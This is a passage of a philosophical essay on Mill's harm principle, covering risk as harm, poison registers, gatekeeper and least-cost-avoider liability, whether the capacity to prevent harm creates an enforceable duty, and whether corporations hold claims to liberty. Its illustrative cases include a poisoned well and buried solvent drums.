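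In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) argues that a risk cannot interfere with anyone's interests, though imposing one may still be wrong. In one of his cases, a machine spins twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. If a perfect predictor knew that 13 would not come out, someone who was looking after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Adam then faced no risk at all, because an objective probability is the best judgement anyone could make from the facts, and here that judgement is zero. This answers Rowe, but if perfect prediction were always possible, no lucky escape would have involved a risk, and the claim that pure risks are harms would apply to nothing.

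Mill's principle requires only that coercion be used to prevent harm. Anyone who bursts in and seizes the gun is trying to prevent a death, whether or not lying in front of a loaded gun is itself a harm. The housemate also has a complaint, which is enough even for the grievance argument, since it allowed complaints about risk. Bowen suggests elsewhere that if the housemate found out, she would feel that the woman had wronged her, and not merely acted wrongly. Whether risk is itself a harm would matter a great deal if the law could act only against harms. Adler (2003) concludes in *Risk, Death and Harm* that if liability requires harmfulness, imposing a risk, in the statistical sense, should be neither a tort nor a crime.

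The debate matters more for compensation. Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law. If Bowen is right, the housemate who slept through the night has no loss for a court to compensate, but the state can still punish the woman with the gun.

### Small risks and good evidence

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so the law cannot forbid all of it. Even a careful driver on her way to buy milk might kill a pedestrian. The law has to consider how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what reason there is for the conduct. Edwards observes that even a tiny risk is unjustifiable if the possible harm is great and there is little or no reason to act. Playing Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate would still be wrong if the revolver had a million chambers. An ambulance driver may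 impose a much larger risk on the people she passes, because her patient may die if she does not hurry.

Whether coercion is justified depends on the probability of harm that the available evidence supports. In another of Rowe's cases, which Stefánsson also discusses, Beth aims a revolver at Adam. She believes that one of its six chambers holds a live round, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. Someone who saw her load it, and knew no more than she did, would be right to wrestle her to the ground.

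Mill's examples all rest on evidence about a particular person or thing. The violent drinker has a conviction, and the would-be criminal is "evidently preparing" his crime. An officer may hold someone back from a bridge that has been "ascertained to be unsafe". Mill had reason to insist on such evidence, because he thought governments were much more likely to abuse a power to prevent crimes than a power to punish them. Almost any legitimate freedom, he argued, could fairly be described as making some offence easier.

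The case for a ban depends heavily on the evidence that the people it restrains would do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 in every 100 men with a conviction for drunken violence will attack someone else if they go on drinking, and that one in every 100 other men will. For every 100 men forbidden to drink, a ban on the first group would restrain 70 harmless men to stop 30 attackers, while a ban on the second would restrain 99 to stop one. The attacks are equally bad in both groups, but there is much of a case for a ban only in the first.

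### When nobody knows the odds

Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment on a new virus. Its scientists can explain how the virus might escape and kill a million people, but nobody has run such an experiment, so they have no past results from which to estimate the odds. Mill's examples are little help, because in each of them someone already knows about the danger.

Treating the unknown probability as zero would be a mistake, because the laboratory could then escape regulation by deliberately not investigating the risk. It would also be wrong to treat the worst case as certain. That would rule out the experiment, but it might equally rule out banning it, since the work could lead to a vaccine that saves a million people from a natural outbreak.

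It is more useful to ask how likely the disaster would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Suppose sealed doors would cost £10 million, and the government usually spends up to £2 million to prevent one death. A million deaths then count as a loss of £2 trillion, so the doors are worth buying if they reduce the chance of disaster by at least 1 in 200,000. If banning the experiment would cost £5 billion in lost research, the ban is worth it only if it reduces the chance by at least 1 in 400. Suppose also that experts can only put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and that either measure would remove nearly all of it. Throughout that range, the doors are worth buying and the ban is not worth it. The government can therefore require the doors without settling the exact probability.

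By this reasoning, a large enough imaginary harm could justify anything. If someone claims that the experiment might kill everyone on earth, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to support expensive precautions. So the law should also require an account of how the harm would come about, supported at each step by evidence that does not depend on how terrible the outcome would be. That is a reasonable way to apply Mill's word "definite" to a risk that nobody can measure. People may disagree about what counts as evidence, but courts and regulators routinely deal with such disagreements.

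When nobody can estimate the risk even roughly, the easiest duties to defend are duties to find out more, such as a laboratory's duty to test its seals or report leaks. These duties are much less burdensome than a ban, and they reduce the ignorance that made the decision difficult. The laboratory can hardly object that nobody has proved the danger if it proposes to expose others to that danger and is best placed to investigate it.

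### What Bea's register is for

Bea's sale also creates a risk, but only because her customer may decide to poison someone. Mill would have required her to keep a register of sales, but we still need to explain whether that is because selling poison is dangerous or because registers help catch poisoners.

In *On Liberty*, Mill defended poison registers with an idea from Jeremy Bentham, who called it "preappointed evidence". The law may require signatures and witnesses for a contract so that there will be proof if the parties later disagree, and this makes it hard to pass off a fake contract as real. A poison register works similarly. A buyer can still get poison in a few minutes, but he must give his name and purpose, perhaps in front of a witness, and he knows that the police will check the register if anyone dies. Mill thought such rules would generally be "no material impediment to obtaining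 the article", but a considerable obstacle to misusing it undetected.

So both explanations are correct. An anonymous sale is more dangerous than a recorded one, because someone planning a murder is more likely to go ahead if they expect to escape. Supporters of the harm-causation view can therefore count selling without a record as risky conduct, while supporters of the harm-prevention view can point to the murders that the register prevents.

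We can use invented numbers to see why Mill accepted the register but not the doctor's certificate. Suppose shops in a county sell 100,000 packets of poison a year, ten of them to would-be murderers. The register takes two minutes per sale, or about 3,300 hours a year, and saves six lives by deterring six of the ten. Requiring a certificate as well would save two more lives, but it would take each buyer three hours, or about 300,000 hours a year in total, and 500 farmers who live far from a doctor would go without poison and lose much of their grain to rats.

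Some people would still choose the certificate, and for a deadlier product they might be right. The burden can rise with the damage each murderer could do and with the share of buyers who mean harm, up to an outright ban, which Mill would have accepted if every buyer meant harm. But it should start low, since nearly everyone who bears it is innocent.

Mill was stricter with people who sold drink to be consumed on the premises. He would license only people known or vouched for as respectable, regulate their hours, and withdraw the licence if breaches of the peace kept occurring through the keeper's "connivance or incapacity". A keeper who is merely incapable intends no harm and may never have been violent himself, yet he loses his livelihood, a far heavier burden than filling in a register. The justification is the repeated trouble at his own house.

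The case for regulating sellers is also stronger when they profit from misuse. Dealers in strong drink earn more when their customers drink too much, and Mill called this interest "a real evil" that justified restrictions and guarantees. Bea has almost no such interest, because she earns no more from a murderer than from a farmer and murderers make up a tiny part of her trade. If half her income came from poisoners, she would have a strong motive not to ask questions, and there would be a stronger reason to legally require her to ask.

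### When Alan's choice protects Bea

Making Bea keep a register is different from blaming her for the deaths. Edwards reports that Simester and von Hirsch use the term *remote harm* for harm that an action leads to only through a further contingency, such as another person's "mediating intervention". They think these cases do not fit neatly within the harm principle, and they would allow the law to criminalise such an action only if the person who took it can be held responsible for the eventual harm. Von Hirsch had discussed the problem in a 1996 essay under the name *fair imputation*. Imputing a harm to someone means treating it as something she must answer for, and it is unfair to impute Alan's murders to Bea merely because they followed from her sale.

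Edwards argues that this difficulty arises only for act-centred principles. If we ask whether selling poison is harmful, we have to decide how Alan's choice affects the answer. But if we ask whether a law about selling poison would prevent harm, his choice matters only because the law might change it. Edwards adds that Antony Duff and Sandra Marshall, in a 2014 essay on remote harms and "the two harm principles", draw this distinction and say that a failure to draw it "pervades" the literature.

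Edwards therefore treats fair imputation as part of a separate requirement, that the criminal law punish only wrongful conduct. This seems right, and it explains how the law should treat Bea. The law may require her to keep the register even though she would not be responsible for the deaths. If she neglects it, the state may fine her for the neglect. But it may not imprison her for ten years because the customer she failed to record turned out to be Alan, since that would in effect punish her for his crime.

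Whether Bea shares responsibility for the deaths depends on what she knew and did. Like any seller, she knows that a few of her customers may be murderers, but this gives her no reason to suspect any particular customer. That general risk supports a rule covering every sale, but it doesn't support blaming her for this one. If Alan asks how much he would need to poison a well, however, she has reason to guard against the very decision he goes on to make. He still makes it freely, but she can no longer excuse herself by saying that it was his.

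Encouragement makes Bea's position worse. If she recommends a tasteless brand because the townspeople won't notice it, she is helping with the plan as well as supplying the means. Mill held that people may advise others to do anything those others are permitted to do, but he was defending advice about conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it, not advice on poisoning a town.

A special role can make someone responsible for missing signs that others could ignore without blame. Suppose the town gave Bea the only licence to sell poison on condition that she questioned her customers. Alan is evasive about why he wants it, and she sells it to him anyway because she wants to close early. An ordinary shopkeeper might not be to blame for thinking nothing of his manner, but Bea is, because she had agreed to check, much as Mill's drunken constable had agreed to keep watch. This reasoning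 depends on her already having the duty, so legislators cannot use it to show that she ought to have it.

Bea might also say that Alan would have bought the same poison next door if she had turned him away. She may well be right, in which case her refusal would have saved nobody. But every seller in the county could say the same, and between them they could supply every poisoner. A rule that binds all sellers removes this excuse, because it leaves Alan no shop where he can buy without leaving a record.

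### The safe driver under a general rule

General rules also bind people who would not have endangered anyone, such as Edwards's expert driver on the deserted road. A ban on dangerous driving would not slow down novices who think they are experts, but a numerical limit may, because they can tell 50 mph from 30 mph. If the limit prevents serious harm that a narrower rule would miss, and burdens the expert little, it may be fair to make him obey it.

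Edwards also mentions a man who keeps his firearms in an unbreakable safe. A ban on owning guns would protect people from owners who are quick to shoot, but it would burden this careful owner much more than a speed limit burdens the expert driver. A law requiring every owner to have a safe would not burden him, because he already has one. Where lawmakers can choose, they should prefer rules that make careless people do what careful people already do.

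A burden can be modest for each person and still be large in total. Suppose a town lowers the limit on a two-mile road from 50 mph to 30. Each trip takes about a minute and a half longer, so someone who drives it once a day loses nearly ten hours a year. If 10,000 people do so, together they lose about 97,000 hours a year. We can use the individual figure to judge whether the expert can complain that the town is sacrificing him for others, and ten hours a year is not much of a sacrifice when lives are at stake. But if we looked only at individual burdens, we could also justify a limit of 10 mph, since that too would delay each driver by only minutes a day. The total helps us judge whether the limit prevents enough harm to be worth having.

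The expert has a stronger complaint if the state can easily tell him apart from the novices. If he passed a cheap and reliable test, restricting him would make no one safer, and the law should exempt him, as it might exempt trained ambulance drivers. Without such a test, any overconfident novice could claim the exemption.

Mill accepted some rules that inconvenience everyone because of a few people. His poison register does this to protect others from murder, and he thought the inconvenience trivial. In *On Liberty*, he opposed limiting the number of beer-houses, partly because it would inconvenience everyone on account of the few who drink too much. But that limit was meant to keep drinkers from temptation, which he did not accept as a reason to coerce even the heaviest drinkers. His objection therefore does not apply to a speed limit that protects pedestrians and delays drivers by a few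 minutes.

The safe driver is a harder case for the harm-causation view. He neither causes harm nor risks causing it, so on a strict reading the law may not limit his speed. Most people who hold the view would rather loosen it than give up speed limits, and they can do so by asking whether the type of conduct is dangerous rather than whether the particular driver is. But this concedes that the law may coerce a harmless person because of what others would do. Holders of the view can still stop well short of the harm-prevention view by applying such rules only to people who take part in the dangerous activity. This restriction is not arbitrary, because the safe driver chose to drive and the speed limit also protects him from novices. Under this restriction, no rule about dangerous trades gives the town a claim to the water company's filter, because the company has never sold or handled poison.

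## Whether the ability to prevent harm creates an enforceable duty

The water company had no part in Alan's plan, and nobody had appointed it to guard the well. If the law may make the company hand over its filter, the reason has to be its *capacity*, meaning the ability to prevent a harm regardless of one's part in causing it.

If lending the filter cost the company almost nothing, the argument for enforcing easy rescue might already apply. Suppose instead that lending it for a month would mean closing the bottling plant that uses it and losing £200,000, a tenth of the company's annual profit. The company would survive the loss, but without the filter several hundred people in the town will die.

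The capacity argument for taking the filter has five steps.

1. Serious harm will happen unless somebody prevents it.
2. The company can prevent it.
3. It can do so at moderate cost to itself.
4. So it ought to prevent it.
5. So others may make it do so.

The first three steps are facts about the case. The fourth follows from them only if we add a moral principle about when people must help others. The fifth follows from the fourth only if we add another principle, about when we may force people to do what they ought to do.

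### From being able to help to having to help

The fourth step would follow from the principle behind the shallow pond argument. Singer (1972) stated that principle in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. It holds that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". His weaker version requires us to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought this version was enough to show that people in rich countries should give money to refugees from East Bengal instead of buying clothes they did not need for warmth.

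The two versions may have different implications for the filter. If the plant closes, its workers may lose a month's wages, which is surely morally significant, so the weaker version might let the company keep its filter. The stronger version would not, because lost wages are not comparable to hundreds of deaths. But Singer accepts that, given the state of the world, the stronger version also requires us to work full time to relieve great suffering.

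The fourth step therefore needs a principle between the two, and most people probably hold one already. They would expect a passer-by to miss a day's work to save a child, even if he needed the money, but not to ruin himself. Such a principle requires us to accept a significant loss when the harm is far greater and the loss leaves our own life or business intact. This is vague, but it clearly covers losing a tenth of one year's profit to save hundreds of lives.

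Singer gives less help with the fifth step. He considers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson's objection that people might stop obeying a moral code altogether if it were too demanding. He doubts this, and adds that such worries concern only "what we should require from others", not what we ought to do ourselves. So someone could agree with everything he says about famine and still deny that the state may fine people who give nothing.

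The example of the man sitting on the lifebelt suggested that others may enforce a duty to help when a life depends on it, nobody else can help, and the burden is small. The company's case meets the first two conditions, but the burden is not small. The fifth step is therefore weakest where the capacity argument goes beyond easy rescue, unless the town can reduce the burden by paying for it.

### Choosing among the able

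In *Distributing Responsibilities*, the political philosopher David Miller (2001) considered a "capacity principle" for deciding who should put a bad situation right. It assigns this responsibility to agents according to their ability to discharge it. Miller objected that the principle doesn't separate how effective an agent would be from how great a burden acting would be for them. In his example, which Ballivian (2019) quotes in *The Capacity to Aid*, the strongest swimmer on a beach is fearful, so a rescue would cause him great distress. It isn't obvious that he should attempt the rescue rather than a slightly weaker swimmer who would mind less.

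Ballivian replies that capacity consists only of ability and opportunity, and that the burden of helping is a separate matter. He imagines two people who could save a drowning child, one in a swimsuit and the other in work clothes that the sea would ruin. He thinks they have equally strong obligations. He may be right, in that both would be to blame if they let the child drown. But only one of them needs to swim, and it makes sense to send the one in the swimsuit. Any law that compels people to help has to consider the burden as well as capacity, because the law imposes that burden.

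According to a thesis by Dzah, Miller's later "connection theory" gives equal weight to capacity and five other factors: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, responsibility for the outcome, benefit and community. Alan has most of these connections to the deaths, but he cannot get the poison out of the water. The company has only capacity, and perhaps community if it is a local firm. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) reworks Miller's theory and argues that rich people must help to relieve poverty and environmental damage because they have a special relationship to the situation as well as the capacity to help. The company has no such relationship to the poisoning.

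Some agents can prevent harm by influencing what other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* explains Onora O'Neill's distinction between first-order and second-order responsibilities, which Simon Caney applied to climate change. A first-order responsibility might be to cut one's own emissions or pay for flood defences. A second-order responsibility is to make sure others meet their first-order ones, for example by taxing carbon or making clean energy cheaper.

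Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that people with more power to influence others have a greater responsibility to use it, other things being equal. If two people could both press a university to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies, the one with more influence has more reason to try. But he says it might be unfair to ask anything of people who have far less than they are entitled to. His examples are of people campaigning, doing research and bringing lawsuits, and he does not suggest fining a lawyer who declines to sue.

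The company would have a second-order responsibility if it could stop Alan, perhaps by keeping him off land he has to cross to reach the well. Lending the filter is different, because it makes up for Alan's failure to do his duty instead of making him do it. Caney treats this as a separate response to people who fail in their duties, and compares it to marking a colleague's share of the exam scripts as well as one's own. Demanding this of people is harder, since they can fairly say the job was someone else's.

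### Least-cost avoiders and gatekeepers

One way lawyers and economists choose who should prevent a harm is to identify the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea, and Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, used it to support strict liability, under which a party may have to pay for a harm even if it was not careless. They preferred their test to one named after the American judge Learned Hand, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent.

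The least-cost avoider need not be at fault. A Federalist Society explainer uses the example of a factory that pollutes a neighbouring household. The factory may be in the best position to prevent the pollution because it controls its machinery and knows the most about it. But the household, which was "kind of sitting there not bothering anyone," might have to move if that would be cheaper.

Even in that example, the law chooses between two parties to the same dispute. A court that hears an accident case does not usually look for a stranger who could have prevented the accident more cheaply. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, Professor Rizzo doubts that courts can reliably identify the cheaper cost avoider, because technology keeps changing and social cost has no objective measure. Identifying that party would be even harder if every firm in the country were a candidate.

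*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) defines *gatekeeper liability* as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can stop a fraud by refusing to sign false accounts. Bea is a gatekeeper because Alan needs her poison, but the water company is not, because he needs nothing from it. Gatekeeper liability therefore depends on the capacity to prevent harm, but only among people whose cooperation the wrongdoer needs, so it gives little support to coercing a complete outsider.

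Making firms use their power over others also has a danger that borrowing a firm's filter does not, because a firm that has to police its suppliers gains power over them. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules under which firms must reserve the right to inspect other businesses and must pressure or punish those that break the law. It warns that a badly designed scheme of this kind creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority."

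### The cheapest of three

In a hypothetical case, a scrapyard owner has illegally buried drums of solvent beside a river, and they have begun to leak. If nobody acts, the expected harm to people downstream (its size multiplied by its probability) is £100,000. Three parties could each avert £50,000 of it. The scrapyard owner could dig up the drums he can still reach. The dealer that lawfully sold him the solvent could treat the leak with a chemical it makes. An unconnected firm upstream could dilute the solvent by releasing water from its reservoir.

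| | Part in the harm | Cost of acting | Harm averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapyard owner | Buried the drums illegally | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Dealer | Sold the solvent lawfully | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Firm upstream | None | 4 | 50 | 46 |

If only cost matters, the law should impose the duty on the upstream firm. But if the law may coerce only those who contributed to the harm, it should impose the duty on the dealer, who can do the same job for 10. The choice matters less if the three measures would all avert the same 50, because leaving the firm alone then costs only 6 more. That seems a reasonable price for not coercing a firm that did not contribute to the harm.

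But suppose the dealer's treatment and the firm's water would each avert a different half of the harm. Together they would avert all of it for 14. If the law leaves the firm alone, the dealer can still avert one half for 10, but people downstream suffer the other half unless the scrapyard owner spends 60 to avert it. The remaining harm and the dealer's costs come to 60, which is 46 more than if the firm had also acted. The requirement of contribution therefore adds much more to the total of harm and costs when no contributor can replace the outsider than when one can.

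The table is misleading about the scrapyard owner because it ignores that he had no right to bury the drums. The law may impose costs on a wrongdoer that it could not fairly impose on anyone else, even when, as here, digging up the drums costs more than the harm it averts. A thief, similarly, must return a painting even if returning it costs him more than the owner gains. If the scrapyard owner is the only person who can act, the law may order him to dig, but if someone else can protect the people downstream for 4 or 10, it would be more sensible to let them do it and charge him.

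### Paying for the filter

If the town pays the water company the £200,000 it would lose, plus something for its trouble, the company's burden almost disappears and the case becomes much more like an easy rescue. States already compel people to sell land for roads and railways, usually with far less at stake than hundreds of lives.

Compensating the company does not remove its complaint that someone else decided how to use its property. If your neighbour takes your car without asking and leaves enough cash to cover its use, you can still object. Your objection would be much weaker if you had just refused to lend him the car to drive a dying child to hospital. Similarly, the company's remaining complaint should count for something, but not enough to outweigh hundreds of deaths. It could well outweigh the saving of 6 in the solvent case.

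Compensation works best for losses that money can make up for. The state may not take your kidney just because it offers a good price, and it cannot easily compensate a doctor for making her act against her religion. Coercing people because they are able to prevent harm is therefore easier to justify when they only temporarily lose the use of their property than when they must give up part of their body or violate their conscience.

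The town also has to decide how much to pay. If it had to pay whatever the company asked, the company could demand almost everything the town owned, since the townspeople would otherwise die. If it paid only for the month's lost sales, it would not compensate the company for customers who switch permanently to a rival brand. A fair price would cover the whole loss but not the extra amount that desperate people would pay. The town should offer this price before it threatens anyone. If the company accepts, coercion is unnecessary, so Edwards's condition of necessity rules it out.

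A supporter of the harm-causation view may object that, however generous the terms of the loan, the state still needs a reason to force them on a company that has done no harm. The capacity argument gives one, which is that the company ought to save the town and its refusal would be fatal. Compensation matters because it answers the company's claim that the burden is too heavy for anyone to enforce that duty.

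### Competence, limits and wrongdoers

Duties based on the capacity to prevent harm fall on people who have made the effort to acquire it. That seems unfair, and it may also leave fewer people able to help. Suppose a firm would gain £3,000 a year from owning a spare pump, but expects the authorities to commandeer it once every ten years, at a loss of £40,000 each time. The duty would cost the firm an average of £4,000 a year, more than it would gain from the pump, so the firm would not buy one and the authorities could not use it in a flood.

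Full compensation solves this problem for pumps and filters, and slightly generous compensation might even encourage firms to buy them. But compensation does not solve every version of the problem. Tuch (2017) notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Similarly, if a company could be punished for failing to notice that it might have helped, it would have a reason not to learn about dangers nearby. The law can reduce this incentive by penalising a company only if it disobeys a direct order to help.

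Another worry is that duties based on capacity have no natural limit. Singer, like Unger, thinks distance makes no moral difference, so there will always be more people a firm could help. As with easy rescue, lawmakers can draw a line even if Singer is right about what morality requires. They can confine emergency orders to grave and immediate dangers and limit how often they call on the same firm. More importantly, they can prepare for emergencies that are likely to happen again. If someone poisons a well in the county every few years, the county should buy its own filter with tax money instead of sending for the company's each time, because a tax spreads the burden and people can plan for it.

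This reply is weaker if the county is too poor to buy a filter or nobody can make another one, because the company might then face the same demand repeatedly. Even with compensation, it would gradually lose control of its business, and its complaint would grow stronger with each order.

Duties based on capacity may also let wrongdoers avoid responsibility. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory might not hold states responsible for remedying deprivation even when they caused it and are to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the principle that those most able to pay should meet the costs of climate change complain that it separates who pays from who caused the problem.

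Ordering the company to lend its filter does not excuse Alan, since the state can still imprison him and make him pay what he can. But the state has to use these powers. Suppose the scrapyard owner saved 30 in disposal fees by burying the drums. If the firm upstream deals with half the leak and he pays only its costs of 4, he is 26 better off than if he had obeyed the law. He and others like him would learn that they can leave the cleanup to people more able to do it. He should therefore pay a fine or damages on top of the firm's costs.

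It is also unclear whom the law should order to act when several parties are equally able. Suppose five companies own suitable filters. Each can ask why it should be the one to close its plant, and if they all wait for one another, nobody helps. Singer agrees with Unger that nobody is excused from helping because others could help too. He argues that even if £5 from everybody would be enough for the refugees, this doesn't excuse a person from giving more, because not everybody will give £5.

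This is persuasive about what each person ought to do, but a law must specify who will be penalised if the job is not done. In a lecture on climate change, Miller (2008) looks for principles that let each person or group know what they have to do to produce the result everyone wants. A state can supply this knowledge by giving orders. It could ask the five companies for their costs, order the one with the lowest costs to lend its filter, and make the others share any cost that compensation does not cover. Unlike a lone donor, it can also make sure that the others pay their £5.

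The companies might exaggerate their costs to avoid being chosen, and in an emergency the town may not have time to check. The town could then order the nearest company to help and compensate it afterwards. Choosing the second-cheapest filter by mistake would matter much less than having none.

### Who acts and who pays

Several of these replies separate who should act from who should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does the same for climate change. One might think that developing countries should use clean technology but that others should pay for it. The developing countries' duty to act may even depend on the payment, so that they have no duty if the money does not arrive.

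A mixed view of this kind requires the party best able to prevent the harm to act, and the party that contributed to the harm to cover the cost. In the case where the scrapyard owner is solvent, the upstream firm releases its water at a cost of 4, which he repays. Acting himself would cost him 10, so having the firm act saves 6 without making it bear the cost of his wrongdoing.

Wrongdoers often cannot pay. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, Knight discusses Caney's "hybrid view", which combines versions of two principles, that polluters should pay and that those able to pay should. Knight objects that this view gives poor people very limited duties to meet the costs of climate change, even when they created those costs. The objection has some force when someone could easily have avoided causing the damage. It hardly arises in the well case, because Alan should pay first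 whether he is rich or poor, and someone else needs to pay only if his money runs out.

If it does, and Bea kept her register and had no reason to suspect Alan, a small levy on all sales of poison would be fairer than charging her the remaining £200,000. Although she contributed to the harm, charging her that sum would in effect make her answer for his crime. In the invented county that sells 100,000 packets a year, a levy of £2 a packet would raise the whole sum in one year. Sellers and buyers would share the cost of a danger that their trade creates, and none of them would lose their livelihood because of one customer. Alternatively, the town could pay out of general taxes, since everyone there benefits from the filter.

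A strict supporter of the harm-causation view cannot accept this mixed view, because it still allows the state to coerce the water company. They could adopt a narrower view, on which the state may coerce only contributors and uses cost to choose among them. In the solvent case, the state would then coerce the dealer, which works well enough when the dealer can replace the firm upstream. In the well case, Alan and Bea both contributed to the danger, but neither can take the poison out of the water. If the company refuses a fair price for the loan of its filter, the narrower view requires the state to let several hundred townspeople die.

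## Corporations and other organised agents

So far we have weighed the water company's complaints much as we would a neighbour's. But a company cannot be imprisoned and has no life of its own to lead, and Mill may never have meant his principle to protect companies.

Mill's wording suggests that he was thinking of people. The principle limits power over "any member of a civilized community", and Mill also writes of mankind interfering with the liberty of "any of their number", which would not include a company. A company also does not develop its character by making its own choices, which was one of Mill's main reasons for leaving people alone. But *On Liberty* also defends people's freedom to unite "for any purpose not involving harm to others", and warns that a country whose "great joint-stock companies" had become branches of the government would be free only in name. Mill therefore had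 reasons to limit government control of companies, but none of them requires companies to have their own claim to liberty.

Later writers have given four very different accounts of where this leaves a company that has harmed nobody.

### Whether there should be companies at all

The most radical account holds that a state that took the harm principle seriously could not create companies. Cohen (2021), in *The Harm Principle and Corporations*, uses a strict version of the principle, under which only preventing or rectifying harm can justify government action, including making laws. By harm he means a wrongful setback to someone's interests. He argues that corporate law neither prevents nor rectifies harm, so nothing justifies it. Corporations could not exist without corporate law, so there ought to be none. He does not attribute this conclusion to Mill, and it does not depend on any company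 having behaved badly.

According to Cohen, the state mainly gives a company protection from other people's debts. Suppose a court orders ABC Corporation to pay $10 million for dumping toxic waste, but ABC has only $3 million. Bill, its majority shareholder, has $200 million, all of it from ABC's dividends. Because of *limited liability*, he will probably keep it all if he took no part in running the firm. *Entity shielding* protects a company from its owners' debts. If Jay, who runs DEF Corporation and owns 51% of it, gambles away $10 million he does not have, his creditors cannot take the money from DEF's reserves.

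Both protections make it easier to raise money from strangers. Investors could get much the same result by writing suitable clauses into every contract with customers, suppliers and employees. Cohen accepts such clauses but objects to the government providing the protections for investors.

On this view, the water company would lose its corporate status without having hurt anyone, but its owners could carry on as a partnership. They would then have strong protection, since Cohen holds in a companion article, *The Harm Principle and Corporate Welfare*, that a government should not interfere with anyone's commercial activity unless they cause harm or are about to. But he adds in a footnote that the interference may extend to people other than the one causing the harm, since the state has to tax them to pay for the police. If the state may tax people to stop Alan, it is not obvious why it may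 never borrow a partnership's filter.

Abolishing corporations could leave employees and customers much worse off. Cohen accepts that people might stay poor for longer, though he thinks there would be fewer harms and perhaps more equality. He points out that the New York Stock Exchange began as a voluntary organisation, so large markets might have developed without the state's help. Someone who was sure of the strict principle could accept these losses.

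The weaker part of the argument is the claim that corporate law neither prevents nor rectifies harm. Cohen defends contract law because it protects people from harm. If Cody signs a lease on Maria's flat and then refuses to pay, he wrongfully sets back her interests, and the law can make him pay. Entity shielding sometimes protects people from harm too. Suppose DEF has $200 million and owes $150 million to villagers it has poisoned, while Jay's gambling debts have grown to $100 million. If Jay's creditors could collect from DEF first, the villagers would be $50 million short. Cohen might reply that legislators do not pass corporate laws to protect poisoned villagers, but his premise is about what can justify a law, whatever the legislators intended.

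Limited liability is harder to defend in this way, since it leaves the victims of ABC's waste $7 million short. Cohen's argument is therefore a reason to be suspicious of limited liability towards strangers who never agreed to it, but does not discredit corporate law as a whole.

### Strings attached

If a company owes its existence to the state, perhaps the state may decide how it must behave. In *Beyond Public and Private*, the political scientist David Ciepley argues that governments grant corporations both their legal personhood and their authority over the people inside them, and that a corporation is therefore more than a group of property owners who have contracted with one another. He calls corporations "franchise governments" and wants distinct rules for them, because they are neither simply private nor simply public.

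This suggests a reply to companies that complain of coercion. Limited liability is a privilege, and anyone who dislikes its conditions can trade without it. *Regulation Enables* (Williams 2018) mentions a referee's similar point about regulation in general, that the rules of a market are conditions rather than restrictions because no corporation has to enter it. So if the water company's charter had required bottlers to lend their equipment for a fair price in an emergency, the company could hardly complain about having to do so, even though it had harmed nobody.

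The reply works best when the condition addresses a danger the privilege creates. Because ABC had limited liability, $7 million of damage went unpaid. If every such firm had to carry $10 million of insurance, the victims would get their money. The rule would also bind firms that never spill anything, but they too have the limited liability that makes the insurance necessary.

Other conditions are harder to justify. A government could not justifiably make incorporation depend on the directors' going to church, even if they could trade as a partnership instead. If all their rivals have limited liability, they may not really be free to do without it. The town would also have a weaker case if it added the duty to lend equipment after the company had built its plant, since the owners had invested on different terms.

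A more basic objection is that almost everything in a market depends on the state. *The Corporation's Governmental Provenance and Its Significance* (2018) argues that markets and contracts need government too, so corporations are not morally special just because government creates them. Bea's shop depends on contract law just as the water company depends on corporate law. If relying on the law were enough to cancel a claim to liberty, she would have no such claim either. The article concludes that the state has some justification for rearranging both kinds of business to serve social and political values, but that argument is about markets and doesn't rest on anything distinctive about corporations.

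Claassen discusses this objection and defends a more specific duty. He argues that directors owe society a duty not to dominate others in the economy, as well as a duty to create wealth. The duty not to dominate might stop the water company from charging whatever it likes for the filter, because the whole town depends on the company. It is less clear that this duty would require the company to lend the filter at all.

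Enforcing the conditions can also hurt people who never asked for the privilege. If the state dissolves a company for breaking the terms of its charter, the shareholders lose a protection they chose, but the company's cleaners and drivers also lose their jobs.

### A board that disagrees with its directors

A company might owe the town something more directly, as an agent with duties of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea that such agents exist. A *corporate agent* here is an organisation that uses a decision procedure to form aims and act on them as one body. List and Pettit argue that its judgements are not simply the sum of its members' opinions.

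The town's request for the filter illustrates why. Suppose the company's three directors all agree that it should lend the filter if the well is poisoned and the plant can safely close. They vote as follows.

| | Is the well poisoned? | Can the plant safely close? | Should we lend the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
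| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for lending the filter, and a majority votes against lending it. A board that wants to act on its reasons needs a rule to prevent this, such as voting only on the reasons and doing whatever follows from them. The company would then lend the filter although two of its three directors think it should not, so we cannot explain the decision by saying that most of them wanted it.

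Williams similarly argues that it makes sense to hold a court accountable, but not a crowd, because only the court has a structure for weighing reasons. A company that can understand the town's request, consider it and send a lorry with the filter seems capable of having a duty to send it. The argument for enforcing easy rescue did not require the rescuer to have caused the danger or to be human. So a company that has harmed nobody may still owe help to people in mortal danger.

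A company can be an agent without having a person's claim to liberty. List and Pettit themselves deny that corporate agents should have the same rights as people, because they think only the interests of individuals matter in the end.

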